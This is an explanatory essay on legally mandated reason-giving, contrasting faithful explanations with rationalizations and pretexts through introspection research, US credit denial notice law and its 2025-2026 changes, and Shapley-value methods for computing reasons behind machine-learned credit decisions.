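# Mandated reason-giving and whether the reasons given are the real ones

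## Causes, justifications and rationalizations

Legislators and courts often require people with power over others to give reasons for their decisions. Lawyers call this reason-giving. In many legal systems, lenders must give some explanation when they turn down an applicant, as must judges when they rule against a party and agencies when they change a policy. Jurists and psychologists have argued for most of a century about whether the reasons people give under such a duty are the ones that moved them, or an account they put together to meet the requirement. Lenders, employers and public bodies now leave many decisions to software, and regulators have begun to demand explanations of those decisions too.

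Suppose a bank officer refuses an applicant a $15,000 loan because of her address. The officer has seen several loans in that neighbourhood go bad, and would have approved an identical application from the other side of town. The bank's lending policy allows officers to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income, and hers are 43 per cent. The officer can therefore defend the refusal under the policy, but waives that limit most weeks and would have found another ground if her figure had been 30 per cent. The officer writes to her that her debts are too high relative to her income.

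Everything in the letter is true. But if she brings the figure down to 35 per cent by paying off a credit card and applies again, she will get another refusal, because she still lives in the same place.

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that produced the decision and describes their role correctly, so here it would have to mention the address. A *justification* shows that a decision is acceptable under some standard, such as the bank's 40 per cent rule, whatever caused it. The letter is a *rationalization*, an account that makes a decision look reasonable but does not state what produced it.

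That last definition applies whether or not the officer knows the real reason. The officer may have glanced at the address, felt uneasy, found a number that accounted for the unease, and now sincerely but mistakenly believe that the debts settled the matter. Or the officer may know that it was the address, know that head office forbids using it, and have written "debts" to keep it out of the file. The stated reason is then a *pretext*, a reason offered to hide the real one. The applicant reads the same words in both cases, but the difference matters greatly to anyone designing a remedy. Penalties may deter an officer from lying, but an officer who is mistaken about their own motives doesn't know that the stated reason is false.

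An explanation can also be faithful without justifying the decision. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) imagine a fully transparent system for ranking patients waiting for donated organs. It weighs accepted factors sensibly, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. A complete and accurate account of that system would give everyone grounds to stop trusting it.

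In legal theory, formalists described judging as deduction from rules. American legal realists such as Jerome Frank answered that a judge usually starts with a hunch about who should win and looks for premises afterwards. Richard Wasserstrom, in *The Judicial Decision* (1961), proposed that the realists had studied the process of discovery, by which a judge arrives at a conclusion, while the formalists had studied the process of justification, by which a judge tests and defends it. His example is a scientist who finds a cancer vaccine by writing a thousand chemical formulas on slips of paper and pulling one out of a hat. Although the method is absurd, it has no bearing on whether the vaccine works.

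Most later writers accepted the split between discovery and justification and concentrated on justification, as Silveira (2014) recounts in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*. Joseph Raz held that an action need only conform to the reasons that apply to it, even if the person hit on it by chance. Ronald Dworkin thought that in very hard cases one has to ask whether the decision-maker decided responsibly, which depends on how the decision was reached. Silveira suspects that the two camps are often arguing about different things, because each uses "discovery" and "justification" for a mixture of reasons, acts and processes.

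The vaccine analogy seems weaker in law than Wasserstrom needed. A clinical trial of a vaccine gives the same result whoever is asking. The bank's policy permits refusal at 43 per cent but also permits a waiver, so the officer's file would justify either decision. When a standard allows both outcomes, only the cause of the decision distinguishes this applicant from the one across town who got the waiver.

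Philosophers of action make a slightly different distinction. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that, from the agent's own point of view, moved them to act. A *normative reason* counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. Babic and colleagues use this distinction to criticise *post hoc explanation*, in which a separate process produces an explanation after the decision. A typical method takes a single refused applicant, fits a simple model to the complicated model's outputs for similar applicants, and reads the reasons off the simple model. They argue that the makers of such methods promise motivating reasons but deliver normative ones at most. They would give up on explaining the system's decisions and ask instead whether those decisions are justifiable.

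Even an honest report of motivating reasons can fail to explain a decision faithfully. The officer sincerely believes the debts were the reason, but the address influenced the decision without the officer seeing it as a reason.

### What the duty is for

Whether an unfaithful reason counts as a failure depends on what the duty to give reasons was supposed to achieve. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) finds four purposes in the legal literature: improving decisions, giving people a chance to contest them, respecting the people involved, and supporting the decision-maker's authority, including its legitimacy.

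Requiring reasons improves decisions mostly because an official who knows she will have to write them tends to go more slowly and to prefer outcomes she can justify in writing. This effect persists even when much of the reasoning is rationalization. Frank himself accepted that someone who can find no proper argument for a hunch will drop it, unless he is arbitrary or mad. Having to give reasons therefore still screens out decisions that have no respectable defence, even when the reasons are composed afterwards, but it does not screen out the loan refusal, for which such a defence was available.

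Whether someone contesting a decision needs the real reason depends on the challenge. An American appeal court, as Babic and colleagues describe it, looks for errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. It does not try to discover the judge's true motives, so a good reason is enough. A loan applicant, by contrast, needs the real reason if she wants to know which fact to change to improve her chances, or if she suspects that the bank used a forbidden factor. In the second case, a letter about her debts gives her no starting point for a challenge.

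It is harder to say whether respect requires giving the real reasons. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues take from the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw the idea that coercing people without giving reasons denies their moral agency. A lender who offers a pretext fails to show respect, because it treats the applicant as someone to be managed. A sincere but mistaken letter arguably does better, since the loan officer has at least tried to answer her. Honesty therefore seems to matter more to respect than accuracy does, although a mistaken letter may still lead an applicant to spend a year paying down the wrong debt.

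Supporting authority is the purpose of reason-giving that rationalizations serve best. People accept decisions more readily when they are given reasons, and a plausible reason may work as well as a true one. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren warn in *Lost in Translation* (2023) that machine-generated explanations could win trust in this way without bringing any of the other benefits of giving reasons.

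They also count guidance as part of authority, and a stated reason can guide people only if it holds in later cases. Such a reason is usually broader than the case at hand. "Debts above 40 per cent", for example, applies to every later applicant as well. If the bank keeps to that rule, the reason will cause later refusals even if it did not cause the first, and the letter will have worked as a commitment. Otherwise, the letter misleads everyone who plans around it.

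### How well people know their own causes

A duty to give the real reasons for a decision presupposes that the person giving them knows what they are. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected the classic evidence that people often do not. In one study, 52 shoppers looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, picked the pair they thought was of the best quality and explained their choice. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but none of them mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have affected the choice, virtually everyone denied it.

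In another study, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. A student who had learned "ocean-moon" should be more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of target answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

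People also credit influences that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without a passage describing a baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86 per cent of those who read it were sure it had added to the impact. Students whose version left it out predicted much the same effect.

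Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people who explain themselves may not be consulting any memory of their thought processes. Instead, they apply a common theory of what usually causes such a response and report whatever is plausible under it. When the real cause is also the plausible one, they get it right more or less by accident. If this is correct, it is awkward for any duty to give reasons, because the person who reads a refusal letter judges it by the same theory that the officer used to write it.

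Critics have disputed both the data and the inference. Adair and Spinner, in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), judged the review of earlier research selective. They also argued that the results do not hold if one accounts for demand characteristics, the cues from which participants guess what an experimenter expects. Nisbett and Wilson had already conceded that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They had also conceded that the hidden factor was often only one necessary cause among several, so a participant who named a different one may have been right about what mattered most.

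*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection to the stocking study. It argues that introspection is directed at the process of deciding, whereas the interviewers asked about the causes of that process, so not knowing the causes is not a failure of introspection. This may well save introspection from the criticism, but it does little for the bank officer who must give reasons for a refusal. A shopper could describe exactly how she compared the weave of the stockings without knowing that their position had biased the comparison, and a refused applicant wants to know about that kind of bias.

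The stocking and word-pair experiments show a gap between causes and stated reasons only across a group, since nobody can tell which of the 52 shoppers would have chosen differently in another layout. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to detect the gap in individuals. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

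Participants caught 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) immediately, and at most 26 per cent once the researchers added every swap that came out in later interviews. Otherwise, they mostly explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the genuine ones. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed that they would have spotted such a switch. Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the trick with jam and tea, and participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half the swaps even when cinnamon-apple jam replaced bitter grapefruit.

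The researchers call this *choice blindness*. It implies that fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a stated reason is the real one. People's ordinary reasons may still be true, since nobody is switching the cards in ordinary life.

The main objection is that many participants noticed the switches and didn't report them. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) ran two computerized versions of the experiment with 64 people, measured their pupils, and afterwards asked them to pick out the pairs that had been switched. Pupils widened on switched trials whether or not participants had reported the switch. Participants later identified 83 per cent of the switches they hadn't reported when the images were colour photographs, but only 29 per cent when they were black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material. Pooling the two versions,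 Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the unreported switches. Some participants had assumed that they pressed the wrong key, and others that the switches were part of the experiment.

Johansson had answered an earlier form of this objection, telling the BPS Research Digest that interviews with participants ruled out the idea that they kept quiet merely for fear of saying something odd. Grassi and colleagues grant that people may hold back for other reasons when the switch is a live card trick, and that picking out pairs afterwards partly tests memory and guesswork. A study by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, falls somewhere between these positions. Its 88 participants missed nearly 41 per cent of the alterations to their ratings, but when they knew about the alterations and tried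 to recall their own ratings, they adopted the false figure in only 3 per cent of trials.

If the objection holds, choice blindness is weaker evidence about self-knowledge than it first appeared. For reason-giving the result is if anything worse. Ten people in the colour-photograph experiment never reported a switch, and eight of them said afterwards that they had supplied reasons for the picture in front of them anyway. They knew it was not the one they had picked, an experimenter wanted reasons, and they produced some. (A few may have changed their minds, in which case they gave honest reasons for liking the second picture, though still not for their choice.)

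### The intervention test

If people cannot be relied on to report what caused their decisions, and reading their reasons more closely does not help, the remaining option is an *intervention test*. This means changing one factor while holding the rest fixed, to see whether the decision changes and whether the stated reasons mention that factor.

Suppose an auditor has doubts about the bank. She prepares 200 pairs of loan files. The two files in a pair are identical except for the address, which is in the disfavoured neighbourhood in one and across town in the other. She sends all 400 through the bank's ordinary procedure and collects the decisions and the letters. In 160 pairs both files get the same decision. In 40 pairs they get different ones, so the address changed the outcome in 20 per cent of pairs. She reads the refusal letters from those 40 pairs and finds that 10 of them mention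 the address. The *mention rate* is the share of letters that mention the factor, among the cases where the factor changed the decision:

mention rate = 10 / 40 = 25 per cent

Dividing by all 200 pairs would give a misleading 5 per cent, because in the other 160 the address did not change the decision, so the letters had no influence to leave out. Nisbett and Wilson calculated an earlier, related measure for their word pairs, the "awareness ratio", which divided the number of students who reported that a cue had influenced them by an estimate of the number it had actually influenced. It ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, depending on the word. It could exceed 100 per cent because the numerator included students whom the cue had probably not influenced but who said it had. A mention rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, because it counts mentions only within the changed cases.

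With human decision-makers, the figure of 40 is itself uncertain because officers are inconsistent. If the auditor sent in 200 pairs of identical files, perhaps 12 pairs would still get different decisions. So about 12 of her 40 changes may have nothing to do with the address, and she cannot tell which. If all 10 mentions of the address fall among the other 28, the true rate is about 36 per cent. If many of them fall among the 12, it could be much lower than 25 per cent.

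Taken at face value, the auditor's result means that 30 letters left out a factor that decided the case, but it doesn't show that the 30 officers lied. Some will have been unaware that the address influenced them, just as the shoppers were unaware of the effect of position. Others may have refused because of the debts and the address together, and cited only the debts because they seemed more important. To show that the stated reasons were pretexts, the auditor would need evidence of what the officers knew, such as an email or an instruction from a manager.

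A mention does not prove influence either, as the readers of Updike showed. The auditor can check for this by reading the refusal letters from the unaffected pairs. If a quarter of those also mention the address, the officers are probably mentioning addresses out of habit, and she can't use a mention to judge whether the address mattered. An officer can also name the right factor but misdescribe its role, such as by writing that the applicant lives too far from a branch when the real worry was her neighbours' defaults.

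The test misses some influences. It covers only the factors the auditor thought to vary, and it detects a factor only when that factor changes the decision. An applicant with a hopeless file would be refused at either address, so the test would not detect the officer's dislike of hers, however strong.

This test is also hard to run on people, because an officer who has already judged a file cannot judge it again as if for the first time. Researchers who experiment on judges therefore tend to give different versions of a case to different judges and compare the groups. With a language model, they can ask the same question repeatedly with one detail changed, and look for that detail in the *reasoning trace*, the text the model writes while working towards an answer.

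## Credit denial notices in United States law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. Amendments in March 1976 extended the ban to race, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to know why they were refused. Under the Act's main section, a statement of reasons is sufficient "only if it contains the specific reasons for the adverse action taken" (govinfo, *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition*).

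An adverse action can be a refusal, a revocation, a change in the terms of an existing account, or an offer of substantially less than the applicant asked for. It doesn't include refusing more credit to a borrower who is already behind on payments. The lender's statement of reasons is called an *adverse action notice*.

### Who owes a notice, and what goes in it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B sets out the details in *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it denies credit, the notice must either give the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally. Businesses with revenue of up to $1 million have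 nearly the same rights as consumers, but a larger firm gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing.

The reasons must be specific and include the *principal reasons*, the main factors behind the refusal. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score. The regulation does not set a number of reasons. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and lenders usually treat four as the maximum.

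A second statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders, employers, landlords and insurers to give notice when a decision against someone relied on a report from a credit bureau. Anyone who used a credit score must disclose the score and its *key factors*, which govinfo's *§ 1681g. Disclosures to consumers* defines as everything that lowered the person's score, in order of effect. The list stops at four factors, or five if one is the number of recent enquiries about the person. The Act's section on adverse actions also requires the notice to state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain it.

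The key factors behind a credit score may differ from the principal reasons for a denial, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision. Suppose a bureau gives an applicant a score of 640, mostly because of late payments. The lender would have accepted that score but turns her down because she started her job three months ago. "Late payments" is then a correct key factor, but it played no part in the refusal. Under the official comments, a lender must therefore still give specific reasons even if it has listed the key factors or told the applicant that it consulted her credit report.

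### Naming a factor without explaining it

Four official comments, 9(b)(2)-2 to 9(b)(2)-5, determine how faithfully a notice must explain a denial. Under the first, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Under another, a lender that uses a credit scoring system may cite only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if it will puzzle the applicant (the CFPB's example is "age of automobile").

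The comment between them asks for much less. A lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and may write "length of residence" where "too short a period of residence" would be clearer. American credit law therefore requires roughly the first half of a faithful explanation: the factors, but not their role. (European Union law goes further here and can oblige a company to explain how it used a person's data.)

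Leaving out how a factor counted against an applicant is harmless when this is obvious, as it is with length of residence. It matters more with a factor such as "number of credit accounts", because the applicant can't tell whether she has too many or too few and might make the problem worse.

The last of the four comments covers how to choose which reasons to list. A traditional scorecard gives points for each fact about an applicant, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. Almost every refused applicant has lost points on many factors, so the lender needs a baseline for measuring the losses. The comment describes two. One is the average score on each factor among applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is the average among all applicants. With either baseline, the lender cites the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the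 average.

Suppose that factor A is time in the current job, factor B is use of existing credit limits, and an applicant scores as follows.

| | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants | Shortfall against those near the pass mark | Shortfall against all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: time in job | 10 | 30 | 22 | 20 | 12 |
| B: use of credit limits | 15 | 32 | 36 | 17 | 21 |

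A lender may lawfully compare the applicant with either people who only just passed or everyone who applied. Her main problem is her short time in the job under the first method, but how much of her credit she uses under the second.

An intervention test doesn't settle which of the two is right. She might, for example, have missed the pass mark by only 18 points because she did better than the borderline group on the card's other factors. Raising her job score to that group's average would then add 20 points and get her the loan, while raising her credit-use score to the group's average would add 17 and leave her one point short. With the averages for all applicants, raising her credit-use score would add 21 points and get her the loan, while raising her job score would add only 12. Nobody has made a mistake or hidden anything, and anyone with the scorecard can follow the calculation, but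 the reason for her refusal depends on which group she is compared with.

A notice with room for four reasons would probably list both factors, and Regulation B does not require the lender to rank them. The choice of baseline matters more when six or seven factors have similar shortfalls and compete for the last place on the list. It also gives the lender some latitude, because the comments forbid omitting a principal reason but the lender's method determines which reasons are principal. The lender may use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of the two. Lenders whose models are too complicated for a points table often use Shapley values, which divide a score among its inputs and also depend on a baseline.

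Neither method accounts for what the applicant can change. She could pay down a credit card by next month, but if she needs three more years in her job, she has to wait.

### Who can check the reasons

A different comment requires lenders who rely on human judgment to give reasons that relate to factors in the applicant's record that the decision-maker actually reviewed. The bank officer reviewed the applicant's debts, so his letter satisfies that comment. The letter still breaks the general duty to disclose the principal reasons, but an examiner who opened only that applicant's file would not see the violation.

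With a scorecard, the examiner can use the points table, the applicant's data and the averages to work out what the notice should have said, then compare that with the letter. The examiner can also change one input and run the case again. The applicant can do none of this, with or without a scorecard. She can check whether the stated fact is true of her and dispute errors in her credit report, but she cannot find out whether the same fact stopped anyone else from getting a loan.

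Many lenders combine credit scoring with a loan officer's judgment. If the scorecard passes an applicant and an officer then turns her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the scorecard covered the same factors. If her score falls between approval and denial and the officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both. A notice listing four reasons may then include two that an examiner could recompute and two that depend on the officer's word, without distinguishing them.

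Recomputing the reasons in a denial notice shows only whether they match the bank's scorecard, not why the bank chose the factors on it.

Regulators have worried for some time that lenders send inaccurate notices. Regulation B includes sample forms that list common reasons beside tick-boxes, and the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned lenders against ticking the closest reason when the real one is not on the list. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender believes the profession matters because of what it pays. The circular also cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had cut customers' credit limits partly because they used their cards at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs. The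 CFPB thought "purchasing history" would be too vague a reason in a case like that.

The complaint is an allegation against one company, and it mainly shows that lenders may use factors they would rather not disclose. Estimating how often notices are wrong would require comparing many of them with the models or files behind them. Outsiders will have less data for this in small-business lending, because a rule of 1 May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data lenders must report on these loans (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*).

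### Whether having to explain deters discrimination

Congress hoped the notices would help prevent discrimination as well as inform applicants. The Senate committee that reported on the 1976 amendments called them "a strong and necessary adjunct" to the ban on discrimination. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), a federal appeals court explained the theory that creditors who know they must explain their decisions will be discouraged from discriminating. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) repeats this theory and lists the other benefits Congress expected. Applicants would learn how to improve their credit, lenders would find out when they had acted on bad information, and competition would improve.

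The deterrence theory seems strongest for scorecards. A designer who knows that any factor may appear in a letter to a customer has a reason to leave out embarrassing ones, and makes that choice once for thousands of applicants. The theory is weaker for the bank officer, who had a respectable reason he could give and may not have known that the address influenced him.

*Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a National Consumer Law Center press release (Rouzer, 2026), reports that applicants of colour were still more likely than white applicants to be refused a mortgage in 2023, whatever their credit score, income or loan size. It also quotes Odette Williamson, one of the centre's directors, as saying that the Act and Regulation B have reduced discrimination since the 1970s. Both statements may be true, but neither isolates the effect of the notices. The gap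 might have been wider without them, and any improvement might have come from the ban on discrimination itself, from lawsuits, or from the spread of credit scoring.

The $1 million revenue line in Regulation B could support a better test. Lenders must tell a firm just below the line that it can get the reasons for a denial, while a firm just above it has to know to ask. If notices deter discrimination, lenders should treat minority-owned firms somewhat better below the line than above it. But the test would be weak because firms on both sides can get reasons if they ask, so finding no difference would not refute the theory.

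### The law at the end of 2026

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025. The withdrawal had limited effect because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. For example, the warning against ticking the closest reason comes from an appendix to Regulation B, which the withdrawal did not change.

The larger loss is the CFPB's public position on opaque models. In the 2022 circular, it had said that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. It had also cautioned that a post hoc explanation only approximates the model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation. A lender may now feel freer to argue that a reasonable approximation is enough, but that argument would probably be hard to win because the official comments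 still require an accurate description of the factors.

Bank supervisors have since addressed the subject without adding to the duty to give reasons. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's term for artificial intelligence.) Under it, examiners are to match their scrutiny to what is at stake. But the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The advocacy group Better Markets complained that it ignores the fair-lending risk when algorithms refuse people without clear reasons, as reported in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect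 loan applicants* (2026).

Colorado is about to add its own duty. In May 2026 its legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law with a narrower one, Senate Bill 26-189, which covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The law firm Cooley points out that the new law drops an earlier exemption for financial institutions, so lenders will have to comply.

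Under the Colorado law, anyone who uses such a tool has 30 days after an adverse outcome to give the person affected a plain-language description of the tool's role, according to Legilist's summary. The person may also correct false data and ask for meaningful human review. The state's attorney general has until 1 January to write rules clarifying what the description must contain. These rules matter because a sentence like "A scoring tool recommended refusal and an officer followed it" describes the tool's role accurately but does not mention the applicant's debts or address.

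Human review may help the applicant more, since a person can notice circumstances left out of the model. But it also means that an examiner, who could have recomputed the model's decision, must rely on the reviewer's own account of how the decision was made.

### Stated reasons without the effects test

For almost fifty years, Regulation B also recognised disparate-impact liability, a way to prove discrimination that did not depend on anyone's reasons. Under the *effects test*, a lending practice that looked neutral could be unlawful if it disproportionately burdened a protected group. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need and that no method with a less unequal effect would have worked reasonably well.

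The CFPB removed the test in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the old and new wording. A claim under the Act now requires proof that the lender meant to treat people differently. Neutral criteria are unlawful only if the lender designed or applied them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. The rule did not change the section on adverse action notices.

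The CFPB mainly argues that the text of the Act never provided for an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule, replies that regulators and courts had for decades read the Act as providing for one, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to have the rule struck down, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit on 29 October 2026.

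In the meantime, the rule mainly changes federal law for credit cards, car loans and personal loans, because mortgage applicants can still bring effects claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). Some states also allow effects claims under their own laws.

The rule has been in force for less than five months, so its effect on the stated reasons can only be inferred. Under the effects test, an applicant could win with statistics about the lender's decisions, and her own denial letter hardly mattered. If she has to prove intent, she needs evidence of the lender's thinking, and the letter is probably the only such evidence she has. If the letter gives her debts as the reason, but the lender approved white applicants with the same debts, the mismatch suggests a pretext. Statistics can still help her, but only as a clue to intent.

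Lenders' stated reasons for denying credit probably count for more than they did before July, although nobody has made them easier to check. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the CFPB told Congress in the spring that it was now looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. The trade publication National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Final Rule Reshapes Fair Lending Enforcement Under ECOA* advises lenders that their loan files and underwriting rationale may face closer scrutiny.

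The new emphasis works best against officers who lie. An officer who sincerely thinks that the debts decided the matter has no discriminatory intent to uncover. The effects test could have caught the pattern in his refusals without proof of what he was thinking. If the applicant wanted an unsecured personal loan and the officer never considered race, refusing her because of her address would not be discrimination under the Act on the CFPB's reading. Her remaining federal claim would be that the letter left out the principal reason, and to prove it she would need something like the auditor's paired files.

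Scorecards raise the opposite problem, because the stated reason may be accurate but give the applicant nothing to use. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Suppose a model rejects people with gaps in their rental history, and these gaps are more common among Black applicants but are weak predictors of repayment. The notice would correctly give "rental history" as the reason. Before July, an applicant with figures on the disparity could have made the lender justify using those records. Now, for a car loan or a credit card, she would have to show that the lender chose them to disadvantage Black applicants, and the lender does not have to explain that choice in the notice.

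## Computing the reasons for a machine-learned credit decision

An examiner can recompute a scorecard's reasons because each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the other facts about the applicant. Many lenders now use models that learn from past loans how those facts combine. In such a model, using 80 per cent of a credit limit might lower the score slightly for someone with a fifteen-year credit record and much more for someone with a two-year record.

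Statisticians call this an *interaction*, and it leaves the lender with no obvious list of principal reasons. If a short record and heavy card use raise the predicted risk only in combination, the increase doesn't belong to either of them. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, show that the problem already arises in a model with two factors:

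score = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are facts about the applicant, and the b's are weights learned from past loans. When the lender compares a refused applicant with an approved one, it can attribute the b₁ term to x₁ and the b₂ term to x₂. But the b₁₂ term depends on both facts, and the model does not determine how to divide it between them.

### The Shapley value

Nair and colleagues, who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, use a method from game theory to divide the difference between the two applicants' scores among the factors. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way for players who win something together to share the winnings. The players join one at a time, and each player's share is the amount the total rises when that player joins, averaged over every possible order of joining. In a credit model, the players are the factors, and the winnings are the amount by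 which the refused applicant's score exceeds the approved applicant's, where a higher score means more risk.

For factor k out of n factors, the *Shapley value* is

φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of factors that leaves out k, and |S| is the number of factors in S. Nair and colleagues use a version called Baseline Shapley, in which v(S) is the model's score for a hybrid applicant with the refused applicant's values for the factors in S and the approved applicant's values for the rest. The difference v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) is the effect of switching factor k to the refused applicant's value after the factors in S have switched. The fraction in front of it is the share of orders in which exactly those factors come before k. With three factors, the fraction is one third when k switches first, one third when k switches last, and one sixth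 for each of the two cases in which k switches second.

Shapley proved that no other division meets a short list of conditions. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and a factor that never changes the score must get nothing. But the proof takes v as given, so a lender still has to choose the approved applicant and decide what counts as one factor.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

The procedure starts with a model that predicts each applicant's probability of default, p, and a threshold above which the bank refuses credit. Nair and colleagues mostly work with the *log odds* of default, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because modellers usually fit models on that scale.

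The bank first groups features that measure nearly the same thing, such as several counts of late payments. Without grouping, some of the hybrids would be unlike anyone in the bank's data, and the model's scores for them would be unreliable. Grouping also produces reasons an applicant can understand.

The bank then chooses the approved profile for the comparison, called the *reference*. Nair and colleagues describe several options. The bank could use very favourable values on every factor, or the median or another percentile. It could also use the nearest point at which this applicant would have been approved, or the nearest one that changes only the facts she can easily alter. They regard the choice as a practical matter and say their method works with any of these.

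Finally, the bank runs the model on every hybrid, averages each group's effect over all orders, and reports the groups with the largest averages. Five groups need 32 runs, and ten need 1,024.

Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit card data for 50,000 customers, setting the refusal threshold at a 25 per cent predicted chance of default. One refused applicant had a predicted chance of 29.4 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent for the reference. The age of her credit record accounted for 59 per cent of the gap in log odds and recent credit enquiries for 36 per cent, so the reasons for refusing her were easy to state.

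Another applicant, with an 86 per cent chance of default, shows what grouping does. Without it, the four largest contributions were two counts of late accounts, the amount overdue, and the age of the credit record, so a notice listing four reasons would have used three of them on late payment. With grouping, late payment accounted for 76 per cent of the gap and the age of the record for 30 per cent. (The total can exceed 100 because other factors counted in the applicant's favour.)

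Calculating a value for each feature and adding up the values within a group does not generally give the same result as calculating one value for the whole group. Agus Sudjianto, one of the Wells Fargo team, and Denis Burakov have since pointed this out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They warn that lenders therefore cannot generally get group values from the feature-level output of TreeSHAP, a standard tool. The second Wells Fargo applicant's figures already show a small discrepancy, since the three late-payment features add up to 4.55 log-odds units separately but come to 4.48 as a group.

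The discrepancy can change which reasons the notice gives. Suppose that the log odds rise by 6 only if an applicant has a high card balance, high *utilization* (the share of the credit limit in use) and a short credit record, and that late payments add 2.5 on their own. A lender that treats balance, utilization and record as separate features gives each a value of 2. If it then adds balance and utilization together as "card debt", card debt gets 4, late payments 2.5 and the short record 2. A lender that groups balance and utilization first gets 3 for card debt, 3 for the short record and 2.5 for late payments. A notice that lists two reasons would leave out the short record in the first case and late payments in the second.

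### Whom to compare the applicant with

Sudjianto and Burakov also measured how much the reasons depend on the comparison group. They simulated five populations of borrowers and took 400 refused applicants from each. They compared each applicant with 50 people drawn at random from those who had only just passed, and then with the 50 from the same band who most resembled the applicant on the characteristics the model uses. The leading reason changed for 32 per cent of applicants.

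Errors in the model mattered much less. Because the data were simulated, the formula that generated the defaults was known. Replacing the fitted model with that formula, while keeping the comparison group fixed, left the leading reason unchanged for 93 per cent of applicants.

One applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and was using 53 per cent of a $30,809 card limit. Compared with the random group, late payment contributed 1.87 to a gap of 1.76, and card debt slightly favoured the applicant. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but they used 27 per cent of their limits on average. Compared with this group, card debt contributed 1.14 and late payment 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change between the two comparisons was unusually large. Both answers are correct, because the applicant had a worse payment record than most people who barely passed,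 and more card debt than those who passed despite a similar record.

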